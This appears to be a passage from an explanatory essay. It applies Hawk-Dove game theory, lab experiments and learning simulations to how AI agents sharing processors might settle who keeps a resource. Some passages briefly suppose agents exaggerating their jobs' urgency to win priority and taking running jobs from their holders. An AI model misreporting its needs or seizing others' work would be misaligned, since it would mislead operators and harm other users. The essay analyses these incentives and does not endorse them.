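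People tend to value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. In Gintis's 2007 model, the holder dislikes losing a thing more than the challenger likes gaining it, so the holder puts more effort into the contest. This assumption is less secure for software, because an agent trained only to maximize reward has no aversion to losing what it holds unless its reward or training data creates one.

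If the processor is worth 6 hours to its holder and still 4 to a challenger, holder-wins can spread once only 40% of the population follows it. Challenger-wins remains stable as long as the holder's value is below $C$, because a holder who fights a determined challenger still expects a net loss. A higher value to the holder therefore makes holder-wins easier to reach but usually does not rule out challenger-wins. The resulting rule is also no longer purely conventional, since the holder has a reason to fight harder that does not depend on anyone's expectations.

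*The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* examines another possible tie-breaker, uncertainty about who the owner is.

### What people do in the laboratory

The 2021 experiment by Fabbri and colleagues removed all of these advantages. They recruited 474 participants, mostly students, and divided them into groups of six. In each of 30 rounds, every participant competed with a randomly chosen member of their group for 50 tokens. If one escalated and the other yielded, the one who escalated received all 50. If both yielded, each received 15, and if both escalated, each lost 25. The instructions called the two moves A and B and did not mention property or possession. After every round, participants learned what their opponent had done and how often people in their group had escalated.

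Roles were reassigned every round, so a player who took tokens never had to defend them in the next round. Handing tokens over carried no penalty, and they were worth the same to both players. If any visible difference between the players were enough to decide who gets the tokens, about as many groups should have settled on letting the challenger win as on letting the holder win.

The treatments differed in how players got their roles. Fabbri and colleagues report coordination as regression coefficients and curves, not percentages. Each coefficient in the table compares a treatment with the one in which players worked for possession, and a negative coefficient means fewer pairs coordinated in that way.

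| Treatment | How the roles arose | Groups | Holder-wins coordination | Challenger-wins coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | The better performer in a one-minute slider task possessed the tokens | 15 | baseline | baseline |
| Treasure Trove | The first player to find and enter a hidden code possessed them | 16 | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| Master Red | The first to find and enter the code got a colour label, and nobody possessed the tokens | 18 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
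| Gift | The computer gave possession to one player at random | 15 | −0.38 | 0.21 |
| Lucky Red | The computer assigned colours at random | 15 | −0.64 | 1.71 |

Pairs generally let the holder win in every treatment with possession, although some did the reverse. With random colours, the odds of a higher level of holder-wins coordination were about half those in the Labor treatment, and the odds of a higher level of challenger-wins coordination were more than five times those in Labor. Only one of the 15 groups with random colours showed a clear pattern. In a 2019 working paper, Fabbri and colleagues describe the outcome without possession or merit as a "bullying" equilibrium with very unequal earnings.

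A random colour does not make anyone a holder, so the analysis assigned that role to whichever colour had more often won by escalating against a yielding opponent in the group's first ten rounds. This choice makes some coordination appear even if everyone plays at random, so the gap between random colours and possession is, if anything, larger than the table shows.

The results support merit at least as strongly as possession. Players who had earned a colour coordinated about as well as players who had earned the tokens, and significantly better than players who had received the tokens as a gift. The difference between earned and gifted tokens (Labor and Gift) was only marginally significant. A shared idea that the winner of a task deserves the prize would explain the success of earned colours. The endowment effect cannot explain it, because nobody had the tokens before the contest.

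Earning the tokens made holders readier to defend them but did little to make challengers more willing to leave them alone. Holders escalated most often when they had worked for the tokens and less often when the tokens were a gift. Challengers held back to a similar degree in every treatment except random colours, once the analysis controlled for personal traits such as attitude to risk.

In this experiment the holder could always fight back. Fabbri and colleagues also cite experiments in which one player may take money from another who cannot respond. Many people still take less than they could, so some human restraint does not depend on the holder being able to fight back. Agents that learn only from their rewards start without such habits and would have to get their tie-breaker from the gains and losses in the task, or from chance.

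### When the challenger should win

On some machines it would be better if the challenger won. Suppose a team has reserved a machine and left it idle. Keeping the reservation is worth 1 hour to the team's agent, while another agent with an urgent deadline would gain 8 hours by using the machine now. If each agent is the holder in half of such contests and the challenger in the other half, agents gain an average of 0.5 hours per contest when the holder always wins and 4 hours when the challenger always wins.

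Holder-wins can persist anyway. With $C = 10$, a challenger that fights a holder expects $(8-10)/2 = -1$, so it yields and the machine stays idle. The waste makes holder-wins harder to establish, because it now spreads against challenger-wins only if more than 85% of the population already follow it. But a population that starts above that level can keep the rule even though everyone loses an average of 3.5 hours per contest under it.

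In this example, "the challenger wins" is a proxy for "the more urgent job wins". The two rules give different results when a trivial task arrives while an urgent one is running. Letting the challenger win would interrupt the urgent job. A rule based on urgency would let that job continue, but the rule works only if agents can see how urgent each job is. If agents report the urgency of their own jobs, each gains by exaggerating. An operator can avoid this by setting the priorities itself, as when a scheduler suspends a low-priority job to make room for a high-priority one. The agents are then following the operator's rule, whether or not they would have developed a similar one themselves.

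Taking a machine that a team has reserved but isn't using doesn't always violate the team's claim. If everyone understands a reservation to mean "ours unless an urgent job needs it", using the machine for an urgent job is consistent with the claim. But if the team reserved the machine to keep it immediately available, taking it violates the claim, however useful the urgent job is.

### Taking turns

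Two agents that keep meeting can also take turns. Under challenger-wins they already do this crudely, because the chip changes hands at every meeting. They could instead agree that each keeps the chip for $k$ rounds and then gives it up, so the holder would win any challenge until its turn ended, when the challenger would win.

Longer turns reduce the time lost to handovers. Suppose the chip gives its holder 4 hours per round and the two agents lose 1 hour in total at each handover. If they swap every round, each averages 1.5 hours per round over the long run. With turns of four rounds, each averages about 1.9. If the holder always wins, there are no handovers, but one agent receives all 4 hours each round and the other receives nothing until the series ends.

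Longer turns are also harder to keep to, because an agent gives up more when its turn ends. If we ignore the cost of handovers and assume that an agent that fights and wins at the end of its turn gets another full turn, handing over is the better choice when

$$C \ge V\,\frac{1-w^k}{(1-w)(1+w^k)}.$$

With $V = 4$ and $w = 0.9$ (ten meetings on average), turns of one round require a loss of at least 2.1 hours from a fight, and turns of four rounds require about 8.3. As $k$ grows without limit, the holder never hands over the chip, and the rule becomes holder-wins, which requires 40. With $C = 10$, these agents could therefore sustain turns of up to four rounds but not permanent possession. Turn-taking also avoids Grafen's desperadoes, since a waiting agent can expect to have the chip later.

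Taking turns demands more of the agents than holder-wins or challenger-wins. Under those two conventions, an agent needs to know only who has the resource now. To take turns, it must also know how long the current turn has lasted and who is next, and it must expect to meet the other agent again. Agents on a shared machine could get the first two from a file that lists the order and starting time of each turn. Such a file also creates a claim without possession, because the next agent is entitled to the chip once the current turn ends, even if the other agent's job is still running.

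## How learning agents arrive at a shared convention

Evolutionary stability is a property of conventions that are already common, so it doesn't explain how agents acquire one. Agents on a shared machine have no ancestors to inherit a convention from and can learn only from the results of their own contests. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning, in which agents become more likely to use a strategy in proportion to the rewards they experience or observe, can take the place of inheritance. A strategy can then spread without any agent dying or reproducing.

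### Why small differences grow

Let $p$ be the chance that an agent escalates when it holds the processor, and $q$ the chance that it escalates when it is the challenger. Suppose for now that all agents have the same $p$ and $q$. A holder that escalates earns $q(V-C)/2 + (1-q)V$ on average, and one that yields earns $(1-q)V/2$. Escalating therefore gains the holder

$$\frac{V-qC}{2}$$

over yielding. The same subtraction for a challenger, which faces holders that escalate with probability $p$, gives $(V-pC)/2$.

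With $V = 4$ and $C = 10$, a holder does better to escalate if challengers escalate less than 40% of the time, and a challenger does better to escalate if holders do so less than 40% of the time. Suppose that agents shift each probability in proportion to this gain, and more slowly near 0 or 1, where they rarely try the other move:

$$\dot{p} = p(1-p)\,\frac{V-qC}{2}, \qquad \dot{q} = q(1-q)\,\frac{V-pC}{2}.$$

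This is replicator dynamics applied to each role separately, with the frequency of a move in place of the share of a population.

Both probabilities stop changing at $p = q = V/C = 0.4$, the mix at which agents without roles settle. For agents that know their roles, this point is a saddle, so the system approaches it from some directions and leaves it in others. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.41, an agent in either role loses 0.05 by escalating, and both probabilities fall back towards 0.4. If $p$ is 0.41 and $q$ is 0.39, the holder gains 0.05 by escalating and the challenger loses 0.05. Then $p$ rises and $q$ falls, which widens the gap and strengthens both incentives. Near the saddle, the gap grows at a rate of $V(C-V)/2C$, or 1.2 here, so it doubles about every 0.58 units of time.

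The two equations mirror each other, so agents that start with $p$ above $q$ end up at holder-wins, and agents that start with $q$ above $p$ end up at challenger-wins. Only agents that start with $p$ and $q$ exactly equal reach the mix, and one chance win is enough to move them away from it.

The table shows a run that starts at $p = 0.50$ and $q = 0.45$. The last two columns give what an agent gains by escalating instead of yielding.

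| Time | $p$ (holder escalates) | $q$ (challenger escalates) | Holder's gain | Challenger's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.43 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.30 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 1.10 | −1.33 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 1.85 | −2.51 |

At first everyone fights too much, so both probabilities fall. Challengers face the more aggressive opponents and lose twice as much by escalating, so $q$ falls about twice as fast as $p$. Once $q$ drops below 0.40, holders do better by standing firm, and $p$ starts to rise, exceeding 0.98 by time 4. Up to time 0.4, agents become more peaceful in both roles, with little sign that holders will soon win nearly every contest.

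The holders' only advantage in this run is their initial lead of five percentage points. If challengers had started with the same lead, the run would have ended at challenger-wins. A real advantage for holders moves the dividing line. For example, if the processor is worth 6 hours to its holder and 4 to a challenger, the saddle lies at $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.6$. Agents that start at $p = 0.45$ and $q = 0.50$ then reach holder-wins even though challengers start five points ahead, because escalating gains the holder 0.5 and loses the challenger 0.25.

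The saddle and the dividing line do not depend on this exact learning rule. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, studied policy gradient, a method that adjusts an agent's parameters to raise its expected reward. Their agents turn numerical preferences into probabilities, and the update to the preferences has the same form as the replicator equation. This makes learning even slower near 0 and 1, but each probability moves in the same direction as before, so the saddle and the line stay where they are.

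### Exploration, changing partners and missing roles

The equations describe average changes, but actual learners also have to try moves whose value they do not yet know. If agents pick a move at random in 10% of contests, a challenger that has fully learned the holder-wins convention will still escalate in 5% of contests, and a holder will defend in 95%. Fights then break out in 4.75% of contests and reduce each agent's average payoff from 2 to 1.76.

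Such an experiment looks like theft to the holder and to anyone reading the log. It doesn't threaten the convention, because holders still gain by defending as long as challengers escalate less than 40% of the time. A complete absence of experiments could be a worse sign, because challengers who never test a holder cannot find out that holders have stopped defending, and may keep yielding because of an outdated estimate.

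Estimates also go out of date because other agents are learning at the same time. In the run above, a holder's best move changes at time 0.45. With a step size of 0.1, about half the weight in an agent's estimate comes from its last seven trials of a move. A holder could therefore keep backing down for a while after challengers have become timid. An agent that joins a population already settled on holder-wins has an easier task, because the best move in each role stays the same while the agent learns.

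An agent could try to anticipate how its partner will learn. Bouteiller and colleagues tested one such method, LOLA, in which each agent assumes the other is a simple learner and accounts for its next learning step. When a LOLA agent played Hawk-Dove against itself, it ended up escalating 70% of the time, which was more than in the equilibrium mix and left both sides with lower payoffs. In large populations, LOLA agents did reach the equilibrium mix on average, but they took longer than simple learners.

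An agent that can't observe its role has only one probability of escalating, so $p$ and $q$ are always equal, and learning can move it only along the line that leads to the 0.4 mix. Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 learners that met random partners with no signal of who came first. The population's average settled at the equilibrium mix, but most individuals became nearly pure Hawks or nearly pure Doves. They traced a similar split in Rock-Paper-Scissors to the way their agents turn preferences into probabilities, which means that an agent almost certain of a move hardly learns any more. On a shared machine, such agents would seem to have aggressive or timid personalities, but none would be following a rule about possession.

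Bouteiller and colleagues add that if the same two agents always met, one would settle into playing Hawk and the other Dove. The two collision-avoiding agents in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* settled into similar roles, and which one learned to go straight depended on which happened to find the reward first. A fixed pair can avoid fights without a convention about possession, but the same partner always gives way.

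### When agents choose whom to challenge

So far, agents have met at random, but on a cluster with many processors, an agent that needs one could choose which holder to approach. Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, gave simulated agents this choice. In each round, every agent visits one other agent and the two play a Hawk-Dove game, with the host as the holder and the visitor as the challenger. An agent may host many visitors in the same round or none.

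The payoffs are never negative. An agent gets 1 if it escalates and its opponent yields, and 0 if both escalate. An agent that yields to an aggressor gets $x$, and two agents that both yield get $y$ each, with $y$ larger than $x$. The processor example takes this form if we add 3 to every payoff and divide the results by 7, which gives $x = 0.43$ and $y = 0.71$.

Each agent keeps one pair of weights for escalating and yielding as host, a second pair for the same moves as visitor, and a weight for every agent it could visit. It chooses each option with a probability proportional to its weight, apart from occasional random errors. After an interaction, the weights shrink by 1% and the agent adds its payoff to the weight of the option it used. This is known as Roth-Erev learning. Hosts don't change their partner weights, since they have no control over who visits them.

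Suppose there are 20 agents and every weight starts at 1. B visits A and escalates, and A yields. B's weight for escalating as visitor rises to 1.99 while its weight for yielding falls to 0.99, so its chance of escalating on its next visit rises to about 67%. B's chance of visiting A again rises from about 5% to 10%. A earned 0.43 by yielding, so its chance of yielding to the next visitor rises to about 59%.

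Foley and colleagues ran each simulation for a million rounds. Almost no run ended at the old mix of fighting and yielding. The usual outcome depended on how agents found their partners and on whether they made errors.

| Partners and errors | Usual outcome |
|---|---|
| Random partners, equal payoffs for hosts and visitors | An even split between holder-wins and challenger-wins |
| Visitors learn whom to visit, with errors | Mostly challenger-wins |
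| Visitors learn whom to visit, without errors | A few hubs that follow challenger-wins, surrounded by agents that always escalate |
| Hosts and visitors both adjust their ties | One hub that always yields, visited by agents that always escalate |

The saddle predicts the even split with random partners. For simulations with learned partners and errors, Foley and colleagues plot the frequencies on color maps and don't give totals, but they describe challenger-wins as "by far the most prevalent outcome" when hosts and visitors have equal payoffs. The pattern was the same in populations of 20 to 2,000 agents. Holder-wins became the more common convention only when the payoffs strongly favored yielding as a visitor or strongly discouraged yielding as a host.

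Partner choice favors challengers because visitors return to hosts that yield. Once a host starts yielding, it attracts aggressive visitors, learns from their visits to yield even more often, and becomes a hub. A host that fights gets fewer visitors, so it has fewer contests in which to learn that defending is worthwhile. The hub also visits other agents, and it eventually visits another yielding host by error. It learns to escalate there, which completes the rule of yielding at home and escalating away. The other agents then learn the same rule.

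People in the laboratory coordinated on letting the holder win, and most animals do the same, but these learners tended to favour the challenger. Foley and colleagues conclude that territorial behaviour is probably widespread because territories are valuable in themselves, not because it is a convenient convention. This goes further than the simulation can support, because a host in the model gets some payoff whenever it yields and can host again in the next round. It never loses its home or a half-finished job. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that scarce territories could change the result. The bias towards challengers is more likely to carry over to clusters where agents can see which holders give way and jobs can restart with little loss. On a machine with one processor there is no other holder to approach, so the random case is the better guide.

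### Learning who is stronger

Agents that recognise one another can also learn which of them wins fights. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) models pairs of animals that contest a resource worth 1 in each of 1,000 rounds. Animal A has a fixed chance of beating animal B. The winner of a fight loses 0.1 from its prize, and the loser's payoff is −0.2, −0.6 or −1.2, depending on the version of the game. The model has no holder or challenger, so neither ownership convention can arise.

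Hall and colleagues first let the animals know their chances of winning. They compared 16 strategies, and only one was evolutionarily stable on its own at all three levels of harm. An animal using this strategy makes the move that would be best in a single round, unless both animals would gain from a fight but it would gain more from sharing. In that case, it starts by yielding and then copies the other's last move.

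When the payoff for losing a fight was −1.2, two animals using this strategy always formed a dominance relationship, in which the stronger one took the resource and the weaker one gave way. At −0.6, they shared if the weaker animal could win at least 40% of fights, and otherwise formed a dominance relationship. At −0.2, they shared if the weaker animal could win more than about 36% of fights, fought in almost every round if it could win between 18% and 36%, and formed a dominance relationship if it could win less than that.

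In a second set of contests, the animals had to discover their chances by fighting. One type of learner estimates its chance of winning as

$$\frac{\alpha_0 + \text{wins}}{\alpha_0 + \beta_0 + \text{fights}},$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ represent its initial belief, as though it had already won and lost some fights. When a loss means a payoff of −1.2, it keeps escalating until its estimate drops below one half. With $\alpha_0 = \beta_0 = 1$, a single defeat makes it give up. With $\alpha_0 = 5$ and $\beta_0 = 1$, it takes five defeats in a row.

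The first of these learners did poorly, partly because a strong animal may give up after one unlucky defeat. The most aggressive learners also did poorly when losing carried a large penalty. Successful learners fought briefly and then settled into a relationship without fights, though they fought longer when evenly matched. One simple strategy resisted all the learners. It yields until the opponent escalates once, then always escalates. A learner that starts a fight with such an opponent to test its own strength therefore faces escalation for the rest of the contest.

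In a log, a dominance relationship, like any fear of a strong holder, can look like respect for possession. The difference shows when the weaker agent has the processor, because a dominant rival takes it but a rival that follows holder-wins leaves it alone. Dominance also takes more learning. A group of 20 agents has 190 pairs, and each pair may have to fight before it settles, while a single convention covers all of them and any newcomer. Hall and colleagues do not show that learners prefer dominance to ownership, because their animals never had a signal of ownership to learn from.

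*Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) added ranks to the host-and-visitor model. In a fight, the higher-ranked agent earns $f$ and the other earns nothing, while yielding to an aggressor earns 0.4. With random partners and $f$ below 0.4, every agent followed one of the two conventions, and each convention emerged equally often. Once $f$ reached 0.4, the top-ranked agent had no reason to yield in either role, so it always escalated. Near $f = 0.7$, the convention collapsed, with the stronger half of the population always escalating and the weaker half always yielding.

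In the processor example, an agent that yields to an aggressor gets nothing, so it does better by always escalating if its expected payoff from a fight is positive. With $V = 4$ and $C = 10$, that requires winning more than about 71% of its fights. Smaller differences in strength would leave both conventions stable.

Partner choice protected the convention from strong agents, because the others learned not to visit them. At most about a fifth of the population always escalated, and most of the rest followed the challenger-wins convention. In another version, an agent's rank depended on its accumulated earnings. Hosts that yielded attracted many visitors, earned more and rose in rank. They then began to fight their visitors, who stopped coming, and their rank fell again, so no agent stayed dominant for long. An agent on a shared machine can avoid strong agents in this way only if it can take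 its work elsewhere.

### Learning without a visible holder

Learning can also make matters worse when several agents draw on a pool with room for only some of them. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested seven agents built on small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, that competed for between one and six places. In each round, every agent decides whether to try for a place. If no more agents try than there are places, those that tried score 1 and the others score −1. If too many try, the scores reverse. The agents see only how many agents tried in recent rounds, not how many places there are or who used them last.

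Each agent's language model predicts the next number in this series. The surrounding software calculates the probability the model assigns to everyone fitting, and a separate number, the agent's disposition, determines how far the agent follows that prediction or does the opposite. In the versions with learning, agents adjust their dispositions based on results, while the language models stay fixed. In the most elaborate version, agents also form groups with others of similar disposition.

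When places were scarce, learning increased overload, meaning rounds in which more agents tried to use the resource than it had places for. Overload was lowest among identical agents that didn't learn and highest among identical agents that did. When there were places for well over half the agents, diverse agents that learned had almost no overload. The ranking of the groups by overload changed at roughly one place for every two agents.

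Johnson attributes the change to agents acting together. In the version with groups, the seven agents usually split into two opposed groups of three and one lone agent. A group of three overloads a system with two places whenever all its members try at once, but fits easily into one with five. Groups therefore reduced overload when places were scarce, by preventing larger herds, and slightly increased it when places were plentiful. With a single place, the version with groups was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, even though agents that tended to follow their model's prediction scored in about 84% of rounds.

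The agents that did best under scarcity had an advantage unrelated to their simplicity, because they had a suitable rate of trying built in, while the learners had to find one through small random changes to their dispositions. Johnson's calculation for the simpler agents assumes that each tries with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. With one place and seven agents, that is one time in seven, which produces overload in about 26% of rounds. The experiment is therefore better evidence about this way of learning than about intelligence in general. Johnson cites a separate test in which larger commercial models also did badly at the game. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports the opposite problem from overload, with agents leaving capacity idle.

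None of Johnson's agents could have learned to respect a holder, because nothing they observed showed who had a place. Suppose they could see this, and adopted the rule that whoever had a place in the last round keeps it. With two places, the two holders would score 1 in every round and the other five would score −1. If one of the five tried for a place, the system would overload and that agent would still score −1. Since it would neither gain nor lose by breaking the rule, even a little exploration could unsettle the arrangement. The rule would be more secure if a failed attempt left the challenger worse off than waiting, as it does in the Hawk-Dove game when $C$ is larger than $V$.

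## What happens when agents mistake who the owner is

An agent needs to know whether it is the holder or the challenger to follow the holder-wins convention, and on a shared machine it can get this wrong. Agent B may see that agent A's job has produced no output for an hour and wrongly conclude that the job has crashed. Agent A may restart with an empty context and fail to recognise the job as its own. The learners described so far either knew their roles perfectly or, like Johnson's, had no information about them. Most agents on real machines would have imperfect information.

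Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that fights return when contestants are unsure of their roles. One can calculate from the standard Hawk-Dove payoffs how many mistakes the convention can survive, and what replaces it when there are too many. Unless a source is named, the figures that follow are derived from those payoffs, not from experiments.

### How much error the convention can absorb

Suppose each agent misreads its role with probability $e$, independently of the other. The two readings conflict when exactly one agent is wrong. If that agent is the challenger, both believe they hold the processor. If it is the holder, both believe they are challenging. The chance of a conflict is

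$$m = e(1-e) + (1-e)e = 2e(1-e).$$

When $e = 0.1$, exactly one agent is wrong in 18% of contests. In another 1%, both agents mistake the challenger for the owner, so the challenger takes the chip without a fight.

Suppose an agent believes it is the holder, in a population where every agent follows holder-wins based on the role it believes it has. If the agent is right, which has probability $1-e$, its opponent also believes it is the holder with probability $e$. If the agent is wrong, which has probability $e$, its opponent is the real holder and knows it with probability $1-e$. The opponent therefore escalates with probability $(1-e)e + e(1-e)$, which is $m$ again. By the same steps, an agent that believes it is the challenger faces an opponent that escalates with probability $1-m$.

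Against an opponent that escalates with probability $s$, escalating earns $(V-sC)/2$ more than yielding. So an agent that believes it holds does better to escalate only if $V - mC$ is positive, and an agent that believes it is challenging does better to yield only if $V - (1-m)C$ is negative. Holder-wins is strictly stable, meaning that an agent loses by departing from it in either role, when both hold:

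$$m < \frac{V}{C} < 1-m.$$

Without errors, $m$ is 0 and the condition is the familiar one that $V$ is below $C$.

With $V = 4$ and $C = 10$, $V/C$ is 0.4 and the left-hand side fails first, at $m = 0.4$, which corresponds to $e$ of about 0.28. Losing a fight does so much harm here that agents stop defending once too many of their opponents also think they hold the chip. If $C$ is only 5, $V/C$ is 0.8 and the right-hand side fails first, at $m = 0.2$, or $e$ of about 0.11. Challengers then stop following the rule, because a fight does little harm and errors make them less likely to meet a holder who will fight. The convention tolerates the most error when $V$ is exactly half of $C$, where any reading better than a coin toss is good enough.

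The challenger-wins convention has the same limits, because swapping the two roles doesn't change the calculation. Independent errors make both conventions more fragile without favoring either.

They do reduce what the convention is worth. When readings conflict, the agents are equally likely to fight and to both yield, so fights break out in $m/2$ of contests. A fight lowers the payoff of the two agents by $C/2$ each on average, and everyone therefore earns

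$$\frac{V}{2} - \frac{mC}{4}.$$

At $e = 0.1$, with $V = 4$ and $C = 10$, the average payoff falls from 2 to 1.55. Agents that ignore roles and escalate 40% of the time earn 1.2. The convention's average also drops to 1.2 at $e = 0.2$, where misreadings cause fights in 16% of contests, the same rate as among agents that ignore roles. Yet the convention remains stable up to $e = 0.28$. Between $e = 0.2$ and $e = 0.28$, everyone would be better off if all agents ignored who holds the processor, but no agent gains by ignoring this alone, because the others still act on what they read.

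### Past the limit

The convention does not collapse when errors exceed the limit. Let $p$ now be the chance that an agent escalates when it believes it holds the resource, and $q$ the chance that it escalates when it believes it is challenging. If an agent believes it holds the resource, its opponent escalates with probability $mp + (1-m)q$. If it believes it is challenging, its opponent escalates with probability $mq + (1-m)p$. An agent will mix its moves only if its opponent's probability of escalating equals $V/C$.

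With $V/C = 0.4$ and $e = 0.3$, $m$ is 0.42, slightly over the limit of 0.4. Agents that believe they are challenging still yield, so $q$ is 0. Agents that believe they are owners settle where $0.42p = 0.4$, which means they escalate about 95% of the time. An observer would find this hard to distinguish from full adherence to the rule.

The results are different with $V/C = 0.8$ and $e = 0.2$, where $m$ is 0.32. Agents that believe they hold the resource always escalate, while those that believe they are challenging escalate with probability $q$, which settles where $0.32q + 0.68 = 0.8$, giving $q = 0.375$. Misreadings alone would cause fights in 16% of contests, but these deliberate challenges raise the total to about 44%.

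Both of these half-conventions are evolutionarily stable because of the same tie-break that makes the 40% mix stable. The table shows the example with $V = 4$ and $C = 10$, from perfect readings to readings no better than a coin toss. Agents that believe they are challenging always yield.

| Misidentification rate $e$ | Escalation by agents that believe they hold | Contests with a fight | True holder keeps the chip | Average payoff |
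|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 9% | 90% | 1.55 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 16% | 80% | 1.20 |
| 0.28 (the limit) | 100% | 20% | 72% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 19% | 69% | 1.05 |
| 0.4 | 83% | 17% | 58% | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 16% | 50% | 1.20 |

Payoffs are lowest at the limit and rise again as the readings get worse. At $e = 0.5$ each agent's reading is effectively a private coin toss, and the agent escalates 80% of the time when it reads "holder". Overall it escalates 40% of the time, the same as an agent that never learned its role. So agents with poor information about ownership can do worse than agents with none, if they trust that information enough to fight.

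### Errors slow the growth of a convention

A convention also has to get started. In the error-free learning equations, a small gap between the behaviour of holders and challengers grows because it strengthens the incentives that produced it. Errors weaken this feedback. Near the mixed point, where $p$ and $q$ are both $V/C$, the same equations with misread roles become

$$\dot{p} - \dot{q} \approx \frac{V(C-V)}{2C}\,(1-2m)\,(p-q),$$

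and since $1 - 2m = 1 - 4e + 4e^2$, errors multiply the growth rate by $(1-2e)^2$.

The factor is squared because an agent can profit from a gap only to the extent that both its own reading and its opponent's behaviour track the real roles. At $e = 0.1$ the factor is 0.64, and a small gap takes 0.90 units of time to double, compared with 0.58 without errors. At $e = 0.3$ the factor is 0.16, and doubling takes 3.6 units. An established convention would barely survive that error rate, and agents would take six times as long to reach it as they would without errors.

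Errors do not decide which convention wins, because the dividing line between the two stays at $p = q$. But slow growth keeps a population of noisy learners near that line for longer, which leaves more time for a run of lucky or unlucky fights to push it across. An observer who stops the experiment early may also conclude that no convention was forming.

People in a laboratory behaved as we would expect at the two ends of this scale. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* reports an experiment in which players received a continuous flow of Hawk-Dove payoffs over periods of 120 seconds. When all players belonged to one population, nothing distinguished a player from its opponents, and play converged closely to the mixed equilibrium. When the same players were split into two populations that played against each other, they moved clearly towards an asymmetric outcome. The first arrangement resembles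 $e = 0.5$ and the second $e = 0$, although the players in the second were distinguished by a group label rather than by possession. The experiment did not test what people do when the sign is readable but unreliable.

### When mixed behaviour becomes stable

In the equations above, the mixed point is unstable for every $e$ below one half, so a convention always forms eventually. Game theorists have disagreed about whether this conclusion is right. In *Evolution and mixed strategies*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) tried to reconcile two results that seem to contradict each other. Reinhard Selten showed in 1980 that no mixed equilibrium is evolutionarily stable when players can base their strategy on their role. John Harsanyi had argued in 1973 that every mixed equilibrium approximates a strict equilibrium of a version of the game in which payoffs vary slightly. Strict equilibria are evolutionarily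 stable, so something very close to the mix should be able to survive.

Jobs that differ in urgency illustrate Harsanyi's idea. Suppose each agent knows its own job's deadline but not the others'. Agents with urgent jobs always escalate, and the rest always yield. If 40% of jobs are urgent, an opponent that cannot see the deadlines faces what looks like a random 40% chance of escalation, even though no agent is choosing at random.

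Binmore and Samuelson found that whether near-mixed behaviour lasts depends on how large these private differences are relative to how clear the roles are. They measured persistence by the invasion barrier, the share of the population that newcomers must reach before they can spread. Near-mixed behaviour has a high barrier and is likely to last when the differences are relatively important and agents make relatively many mistakes about their roles. If the differences are unimportant and agents identify their roles precisely, the barrier is small and the behaviour probably gives way.

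A rough calculation in the processor example, which is simpler than their model, shows how the two work together. Let private circumstances make escalating worth up to $h$ hours more or less to an agent than the standard payoffs imply, with every value in that range equally likely. If all agents then move to their best responses, a small gap between $p$ and $q$ is multiplied by

$$\frac{C(1-2e)^2}{4h}.$$

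With $C = 10$ and $h$ at half an hour, the multiplier is 3.2 at $e = 0.1$, so a gap of 10 percentage points grows to 32 and a convention forms. At $e = 0.3$ the multiplier is 0.8, so the same gap shrinks to 8 points, then to 6.4, until nobody's behaviour depends on who holds the chip. With perfect readings, private differences would have to exceed two and a half hours in either direction for the gap to shrink.

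*Evolution and mixed strategies* states that players will ignore role asymmetries where the return to exploiting them is small. Suppose agents escalate 45% of the time when they believe they hold the processor and 35% of the time otherwise. An agent that believes it is the holder gains 15 minutes by escalating if agents never misread who the holder is, but only 2.4 minutes if they misread it 30% of the time ($e = 0.3$). An agent that needs three minutes to find out who has the processor then does better not to check. If all agents reason or learn this way, the convention never starts, even though it would be stable once established.

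A negative experimental result is hard to interpret because agents that ignore possession may be unable to learn a convention, or they may have correctly learned that the available signs of possession were not worth using.

### Independent, shared and one-sided errors

So far the two agents have made their mistakes independently. If both read the same wrong record, they still agree on who the owner is. Suppose a reservation file lists B as the holder while A's job is running. A stops its job, B starts, and they don't fight. The record doesn't have to be accurate to prevent fights. A record that is wrong half the time is no more informative than a coin toss, but a holder-wins convention based on it is just as stable. Foley and colleagues count a coin toss among the cues that can support a convention.

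However, the wrong agent gets the chip. If A's job was half finished, and stopping wastes 2 hours of work as in the earlier example, a record that is wrong 10% of the time lowers the average payoff from 2 to 1.9. This loss is much smaller than the 0.45 from independent errors at the same rate, but A bears all of it when the record is wrong. Counting fights would not reveal the problem. If a record is wrong in 20% of contests and each agent also misreads it 2% of the time, fights break out in only about 2% of contests, but the true holder keeps the chip in just 79%.

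One-sided errors have different effects. Suppose holders always know their role, but challengers sometimes mistake a running job for an abandoned one, a judgement that language-model agents also make. If the holder, A, can defend its job, the mistake leads to a fight. If A isn't watching, the challenger, B, ends the job and takes the processor, which is theft from A's point of view, whatever B believed.

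The agent holding a chip can also be mistaken about who owns it. If its context has been cleared, it may not know that it started the job now occupying the chip, and both agents then yield. In the standard model, one of them gets the chip without a fight, but on a real machine the chip might sit idle.

The table compares these cases at an error rate of 10%, with $V = 4$ and $C = 10$, when everyone otherwise follows holder-wins. The payoffs leave out work wasted by interruptions.

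| Source of error | Contests with a fight | True holder keeps the chip | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent misreads independently | 9% | 90% | 1.55 |
| Both read the same wrong record | 0% | 90% | 2.00 |
| Only the challenger errs, and the holder defends | 10% | 95% | 1.50 |
| Only the challenger errs, and the holder cannot defend | 0% | 90% | 2.00 |
| Only the holder errs | 0% | 95% | 2.00 |

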